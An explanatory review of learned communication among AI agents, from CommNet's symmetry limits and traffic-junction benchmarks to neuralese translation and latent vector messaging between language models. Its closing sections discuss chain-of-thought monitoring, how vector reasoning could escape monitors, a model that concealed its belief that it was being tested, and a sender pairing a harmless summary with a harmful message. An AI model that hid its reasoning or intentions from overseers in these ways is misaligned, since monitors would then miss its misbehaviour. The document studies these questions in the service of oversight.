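Because CommNet is permutation equivariant, two agents with the same view always get the same output, and adding attention does not change this. *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Morris, Barrett and Pretorius, 2022) showed how general this limit is. It treats a team as a graph, with agents as nodes and the links between them as edges. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's vector using a summary of its neighbours' vectors. CommNet does this with an edge between every two agents, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues themselves described it as a kind of graph neural network. IC3Net and TarMAC belong to the same family.

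Morris and colleagues' symmetry theorem applies to the whole family. If two agents have the same view and could trade places without changing the pattern of links or what is seen at any point in it, the network gives both the same output, whatever its parameters and however many rounds of messages they exchange. In CommNet every agent is linked to every other, so any two agents with the same view get the same output.

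When two agents have identical views but one must go left and the other right, CommNet gives both the same probability p of going left. If they sample their actions, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If they always take their most probable action, they never succeed.

Agents that move repeatedly can overcome this problem if they have memory and can observe their own last action. With p at one half, their first moves differ half the time. Once their moves differ, their inputs differ too, and the network can give them different roles. On average, they fail one step before this happens.

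Morris and colleagues consider two remedies that work from the start:

- Unique IDs. Each agent's input includes a different label, so the agents can exchange labels and follow a rule such as "the lower ID goes left".
- Random noise. Each agent's input includes random numbers, drawn afresh at every step, and the agent with the higher number could go left. No agent has a permanent label, so on average the network still treats all of them alike.

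They proved that either remedy lets a large enough graph network approximate any rule that treats agents alike, and also lets it assign different actions to identical agents.

In a test of the remedies, four drones searched a featureless field for a target. Each drone saw only the ground directly below it and its own last action, so the drones had to split up with nothing visible to tell them apart. CommNet's drones needed 13.8 steps when they always took the most probable action and 11.5 when they drew their actions at random, as expected from the argument about memory. IDs reduced these figures to 9.6 and 9.8 steps, respectively. Noise helped less, with 12.6 and 11.7 steps.

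Noise can also make learning much harder. In the hunting game, CommNet's success rate fell from 88% to 48% when random numbers made up a quarter of the input, and to 19% when they made up three quarters. IDs did no harm in this game, but Morris and colleagues suspect their drawback is that a network may adapt to the particular labels it saw in training.

None of this undermines the 2016 results on the lever, traffic and combat tasks, where the agents' inputs already included IDs.

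Limiting which agents can communicate with each other creates another problem, because agents may be unable to tell some networks apart. An ordinary graph network can't distinguish six agents in one ring from six agents in two separate rings of three if all have the same view, because every agent has two neighbours with identical vectors. Morris and colleagues built a task with this kind of ambiguity, in which robots holding a box have to find out whether they are on one large box or two small ones. Adding noise to a quarter of the input raised the share of boxes cleared from 60% to 96% for DGN, a later graph-network method, but only from 79% to 80% for CommNet. Robots with memory can clear both sizes without knowing which they have by alternating between the moves for small and large boxes, though this is slower.

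### Why traffic scores differ between papers

Many later papers use the traffic junction, but the table shows why their scores can't be compared directly. The arrival rate is the probability that a new car appears at an entry point in a given step, once any gradual increase during training has ended. The other figures are success rates in per cent, and a range covers different network modules or reward schemes.

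| Source and level | Cells a car sees | Arrival rate | Silent | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues, medium | 3 × 3 | 0.2 | 79.4–90.6 | 92.4–98.4 | – | – |
| Singh and colleagues, medium | 1 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 54.3 | 89.3 | – |
| Ding and colleagues, medium | 1 | 0.05 | 79.2 | – | 78.1 | 97.6 |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues, hard | 3 × 3 | 0.05 | 73.1 | 77.5 | – | – |
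| Singh and colleagues, hard | 1 | 0.05 | 35.0–47.0 | 50.2 | 72.4 | – |
| Das and colleagues, hard | 3 × 3 | 0.05 | 74.1 | 78.9 (copied) | – | 97.1 |
| Ding and colleagues, hard | 1 | 0.03 | 48.1 | – | 40.5 | 89.2 |

The rows for Ding and colleagues come from *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020), which proposed I2C, a method in which agents learn when a message is worth requesting. In their runs, IC3Net did slightly worse than silent agents on the medium level and clearly worse on the hard one, but Singh and colleagues had found that it did much better than silent agents on both.

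Ding and colleagues say their scores differ from those in the original papers because they made traffic heavier and restricted the cars' vision. Their cars do see less than TarMAC's, but they see as much as IC3Net's, and the arrival rates are lower than the final rates in Singh and colleagues' training. Lighter traffic would explain why silent cars succeeded 79.2% of the time on the medium level rather than 3.4%, but not why IC3Net did worse. Episodes on the hard level lasted 80 steps instead of 60, which gives cars more time to collide, and differences in training or code probably contributed too.

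Papers can report different results for CommNet even with the same vision and traffic settings. With no vision beyond a car's own cell, CommNet succeeded about 90% of the time in the 2016 paper, but 54.3% of the time when Singh and colleagues ran it on the medium level. The 2016 cars had IDs in their input, and training made 30,000 updates to the network rather than 20,000. No experiment shows whether either difference affected the success rate.

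The ranking of methods can also reverse from one paper to another. When Morris and colleagues ran the medium level, TarMAC succeeded in 6% of episodes, CommNet in 76% and IC3Net in 97%. In their hunting game, TarMAC reached 17% and CommNet 88%. They gave every method four rounds of messages and otherwise took their settings from existing code, which may not have suited TarMAC. Scores are therefore comparable only within a paper, and even there a rival method's weak result may reflect how carefully it was set up.

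### CommNet in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use CommNet, mostly as a baseline. In *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025) compared it with IC3Net, TarMAC and two graph-based methods on a traffic junction with five cars. On their measure of success per message sent, CommNet scored about a quarter lower than IC3Net but somewhat higher than TarMAC. In their view, sharing hidden states works well in small cooperative tasks but produces more and more redundant messages as teams grow.

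*When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) used CommNet to represent agents that always communicate. Kaman's method opens a link between two agents only when their estimates of the situation differ by more than a set amount. In the hunting game with five hunters on a 10 × 10 grid, CommNet needed 37.2 steps, IC3Net 27.2 and silent agents 40.0, the time limit. Singh and colleagues had reported 13.1 steps for CommNet and 13.0 for IC3Net on what should be the same task. Kaman's CommNet figure comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence that CommNet is bad at this game.

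Work on new designs has moved on from the plain average. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) compares twelve methods, not including CommNet. All twelve follow a scheme that also fits CommNet: each agent encodes its view, sends the encoding along the edges of a graph, combines what it receives and chooses an action. But none gives each agent an equal average of everyone else's vectors. Six let agents exchange messages only with others nearby, and the other six learn which links to keep or how much weight each should have.

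Some recent papers no longer use CommNet as a point of comparison. Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared their method, *HiComm*, with two newer ones, CACOM and T2MAC, in simulated cyberattacks, StarCraft battles and football. They point out that while methods have changed who sends, who listens and how messages are combined, the message itself has remained a learned vector of fixed length. In HiComm, the receiver instead asks a chosen teammate about one group of objects, and the teammate returns a single unaltered entry from its own observations. HiComm earned more reward than both other methods in nine of ten comparisons and sent up to 23 times less data.

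## Whether people can read the messages

CommNet's training favours messages that help the team, whether or not people can understand them. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus tried to work out, after training, what the cars were sending each other at the traffic junction.

### What the cars sent

Since the receiver multiplies a sender's hidden state h by the matrix C, the researchers recorded C·h, the part that can affect other cars. Even a hidden state with large values has no effect on them if every row of C gives zero when multiplied by h. For example, if h is (3, −1), the row (1, 3) gives 1·3 + 3·(−1) = 0.

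These vectors had 50 numbers each, too many to plot directly. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the top two. The hidden states were widely scattered. Most of the messages were close to zero, even for many cars whose hidden states were not, and the rest formed a few distinct clusters. Cars sent a stronger signal from one spot on each of the four roads into the junction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that the cars learned to stay quiet unless necessary because they all share one channel, and a car can't make out anything if all the others send messages at once.

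To find out what the clusters meant, the researchers simulated only two cars and recorded positions and messages whenever one braked. Of the three clusters they examined, two each matched a single position of the sending car, and the third matched a pair of positions. The messages also coincided with the other car braking at particular cells where braking would help avoid a crash. A message from one of these clusters might therefore mean something like "car entering from the left".

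This is a plausible reading, but the researchers assigned the meanings by hand, based on correlations. The plot shows only two directions out of 50, so messages that look alike on it may differ in the others. With two cars, each receives the other's message unmixed, while in normal traffic a car receives an average of up to nine messages.

The evidence from the lever game is weaker. A plot of the agents' hidden states showed them in smooth order of ID number, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues took as a sign that the agents were communicating their IDs. But this network had learned from examples in which the agent with the lowest ID pulls the first lever. Even an agent that received no messages would do best to pick low levers for low IDs, so training would probably order the hidden states by ID without any communication.

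### Informative messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes how the receiver behaves. Such analyses tend to conflate the two. Lowe and colleagues found a case where agents signalled even though none of them listened, whereas one might expect agents to signal only if somebody did.

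In their experiment, two agents exchanged symbols and then chose their actions simultaneously. Their rewards depended on payoff tables that were redrawn each round and that both agents could see. After training, an agent's symbols carried information about its own next action, and the score measuring this was 0.202 in the smallest game. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it. The score was still 0.198, even though the other agent could learn nothing from the messages.

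This happened because the same hidden layer fed both the choice of action and the choice of symbol. Training made different actions easy to tell apart in that layer, so the symbols differed too. When the researchers used separate networks for actions and symbols, the score fell to 0.028.

In CommNet, an agent's message is the same hidden state from which it chooses its action, so we should expect messages to correlate with a car's position and behaviour even if no other car uses them. Measuring C·h helps somewhat, because a message that C reduces to zero can't influence other cars, but a large C·h may still leave the receiver's action unchanged.

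The fall in collisions is better evidence of listening. Lowe and colleagues accept a higher reward after adding a channel as sufficient evidence that agents communicate, but it doesn't show which message has which effect. To find that out, they recommend changing only the message in what the receiver sees and measuring how its action probabilities change. At the junction, one could send a car a message from one of the clusters when no car is at the matching position and see whether the receiving car brakes. The CommNet paper reports no such test. Cutting the channel after training is less informative, because a neural network can fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages it used to receive were useless.

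### Translating neuralese

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) coined the term "neuralese" for learned vector messages and tried to translate them automatically instead of interpreting them by hand. Their agents resemble CommNet's and send vectors of 64 numbers. Ordinary machine translation learns from texts that exist in both languages, but no such texts exist for neuralese. Even in the same situation, a person and an agent may choose to say different things about it.

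Andreas and colleagues therefore define meaning through belief: two messages mean the same if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. If x_a is what the speaker sees, x_b what the listener sees and z the message, Bayes' rule gives the belief:

```
p(x_a | z, x_b)  =  p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b)  /  (the same product summed over all possible x_a)
```

The program compares the belief produced by a vector with the belief produced by each phrase in a stock of human messages, and picks the phrase with the smallest average difference. It measures the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two beliefs are identical. In this invented example, a listener wonders where the other car is:

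```
                            at crossing   one cell away   further back   divergence
belief after the vector        0.90           0.08            0.02            –
after "at the crossing"        0.80           0.15            0.05           0.04
after "still driving"          0.20           0.40            0.40           1.17
```

The translation is "at the crossing".

One could instead define meaning by effect, so that two messages mean the same if they make the listener act in the same way. Andreas and colleagues use a small game to show that the two definitions can lead to different translations. The game has three shapes. One is large and has few sides. The other two have many sides, and one of these, a hexagon, is large while the other is small. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", but its language has only the words "few" and "many". A translator should render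 "hexagon" as "many" to give the listener the right belief, but as "few", which is false, to get it to pull the right lever.

Andreas and colleagues chose belief because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. They also proved a limit on how much reward this choice can lose in a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1. If the average divergence is at most D, a listener that acts rationally on its beliefs loses at most √(2D) of expected reward. For a divergence of 0.04, the limit is about 0.28. Once D reaches 0.5, the limit is no longer useful because it covers the full range of rewards.

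The method worked well for naming colours and identifying birds, but much less well in a driving game where two cars that couldn't see each other had to avoid a collision. The human phrases came from nearly 400 games played by pairs of people, who sent over 2,000 messages. In the test, a listener read a translated message and guessed which of two situations the speaker had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations. An agent that received the original vectors was right 85% of the time, so translation kept about a fifth of the agents' advantage over chance.

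The listener in this test was a model, whose judgements matched real people's 77% of the time. It scored only 77% even on messages written by people, so some of the loss came from the listener rather than the translation. The stock of phrases probably also contributed. If an agent sends exact coordinates and people only wrote things like "going now", no phrase in the stock can match.

### Vectors, symbols and drifting English

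Vectors, symbols and altered English pose different problems for a reader, but people sometimes say AI systems are "inventing a language" without specifying which they mean. Agents restricted to symbols, such as those trained with DIAL, invent a code. An observer can list every symbol and record when each one occurs, though Lowe and colleagues' results give reason not to rely too heavily on such a list. With vectors, the observer has no list of words to start from. Even a one-number message like TarMAC's may carry several meanings, with nothing marking where one ends and the next begins.

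Agents trained on English can also drift away from it. In 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained chatbots to negotiate over how to divide books, hats and balls. The bots first learned to imitate negotiations between people and then practised for reward. *Deal or No Deal?* reports that when both bots kept learning during this practice, their wording diverged from human language. The reward depended on the deal, not on good English. The researchers prevented this drift by letting only one bot learn while the other stayed fixed.

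News stories that summer described a secret language and a panicked shutdown. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The odd, repetitive sentences were made of ordinary English words, and the paper treats them as a training problem with a simple fix. We can learn little about CommNet from them, because its agents never communicated in English.

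### Language models that exchange vectors

Agents built on language models normally communicate in text. The sender computes a hidden state, uses it to pick a token (a word or part of a word), and repeats until the message is complete. The receiver then turns the tokens back into vectors. In latent communication, the sender passes its internal vectors directly. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 such methods. Some send vectors like those that normally represent input words, some send hidden states, and others send the key-value cache, a much larger store of intermediate results for every token at every layer.

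CommNet's agents also sent hidden states, but the shared idea doesn't establish that later work on language models grew out of CommNet. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier research on learned protocols mainly to make the contrast that those agents had to learn a channel from scratch, while a language model already has rich hidden states to send.

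Their system, Interlat, takes the hidden states that a sender produces while writing a plan, passes them through a small trained adapter, and inserts them into the receiver's input where the words of the plan would otherwise go. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no training, and instead rotates and rescales the hidden states to resemble the word vectors that the receiver normally receives. In one model, the hidden states were about 140 times as long as those word vectors, so the receiver could not have processed them unaltered. In *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger model reasons in vectors and sends some of the results to a smaller one. The table gives scores in per cent.

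| Method and task | No message | Text | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat, simulated household tasks, familiar | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.5 |
| Interlat, simulated household tasks, unfamiliar | 62.2 | 62.4 | 65.4 |
| StateBridge, average of five tests, Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| StateBridge, average of five tests, OLMo3-7B | 71.8 | 73.9 | 76.7 |
| J-Comm, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.6 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
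| J-Comm, graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 39.9 | 46.0 | 54.6 |

Vectors beat text in every row, usually by a few points, but the text baselines are not always strong. A single model that Du and colleagues trained on complete written plans reached 67.1% on the familiar household tasks, halving Interlat's lead. The gains also depend on the method. When Peng and colleagues ran LatentMAS, a rival system that passes on the key-value cache, it averaged 80.0% with Qwen3-4B but only 55.1% with OLMo3-7B, far below text.

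Interlat provides evidence, missing for CommNet, that the receiver uses the content of the messages. Its training includes a term that pushes the receiver to respond differently to the right message than to one from another task. When Du and colleagues swapped in a message from another task after training, success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 61.4%, slightly below the score without any message. The receiver must therefore have been using task-specific information in the vectors.

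The largest reported speed gain comes from shortening the message. Interlat's sender took 0.39 seconds to produce a message of eight vectors, compared with 9.19 seconds for a full-length sequence, which makes it about 24 times faster. After special training for short messages, success was 66.4% on familiar tasks and 60.5% on unfamiliar ones, where it was no better than sending nothing.

Wang and colleagues report that agents write 19% to 75% fewer tokens with J-Comm than with text messages. But J-Comm's sender also takes at least 40 reasoning steps in vectors, which they count separately, so the saving in tokens overstates the saving in computation.

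Coconut, a method from 2024, applies the same idea within a single language model, which feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of writing a word. Sukhbaatar, a CommNet author, is also the second of Coconut's seven authors, but that doesn't show that Coconut grew out of CommNet.

### The dispute over readable text

The argument for sending vectors instead of words is that vectors can hold more information. One token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, according to Liu, while the hidden state behind it has room for more than 40,000. When the model picks one word, it discards the other candidate words and their probabilities. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because a message can have many tokens and most of the room in a hidden state may hold nothing the receiver needs. At the traffic junction, agents could do without most of the bits in their messages. Vectors outperform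 text by a few points, which suggests that text loses a modest amount of useful information.

The case for text is that people and monitoring programs can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. A monitor can flag suspicious passages so that the developer can block or investigate an action. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so a model may write down an intention in its reasoning that it has learned not to show in its answers. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and answers alone. Korbak and colleagues concede that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and warn that developers could easily lose the ability to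 do it by changing how they build models.

In this debate, "neuralese" now covers a model's unreadable notes to itself as well as messages between agents. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, uses the word for a fictional AI's vector-based reasoning and memory, which its developers struggle to read.

Liu proposes a compromise for agents that need oversight, in which a short readable statement accompanies the vectors and the system binds the two together so that nobody can alter one without the other. This protects against tampering in transit, but it can't guarantee that the statement is a fair summary of the vectors. A sender could attach a harmless description to a harmful message.

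### Do deployed models reason in vectors?

The question became urgent in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used "recurrent depth", in which information passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes the next token. Kahn (2026) reported that only part of the model works this way. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm among safety researchers and the reply from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

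The factor matters because it raises the number of steps a model can perform in sequence before it has to write something down. A model with 100 layers can perform at most 100. Running half of its layers twice raises the limit to 150. Feeding its hidden state back 1,000 times, as Coconut's method allows, raises it to 100,000. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a measure based on this idea, meant to support a proposal that companies disclose how far their designs allow hidden reasoning and communication. By Pachocki's figure, Astra is much closer to an ordinary model than to one that reasons mainly in vectors. The reports concern reasoning inside one model, not messages between agents.

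OpenAI nevertheless acknowledged in its safety overview that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo reported that Korbak, by then at OpenAI, attributed this to the model's greater intelligence, not its architecture, and said there was no good substitute for reading chains of thought. A more capable model can do more without writing anything down. Architecture can also contribute. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

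Tools for reading vectors have improved since 2017. One tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal vector makes a model more inclined to say later. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, and Bergmann (2026) discusses the research in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*. J-Comm uses the lens to build part of its messages, which each include 32 tokens and their strengths. An observer could print these out, so latent messages need not be completely unreadable, although a weighted list of words falls far short of an explanation.

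*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes vectors in whole sentences. One language model describes a vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt vector close to the original. This method can write new phrases, whereas Andreas and colleagues could only choose from phrases that people had already used. When the researchers used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, and they confirmed these findings by other methods.

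The training does not directly reward true or clear descriptions, so two models could in principle settle on wording that works between them but misleads a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but they studied vectors inside a single model. The method might also work on Interlat's messages, which are hidden states of a language model too, but someone would have to train it for each sender and then check the translations against what the receiver does.
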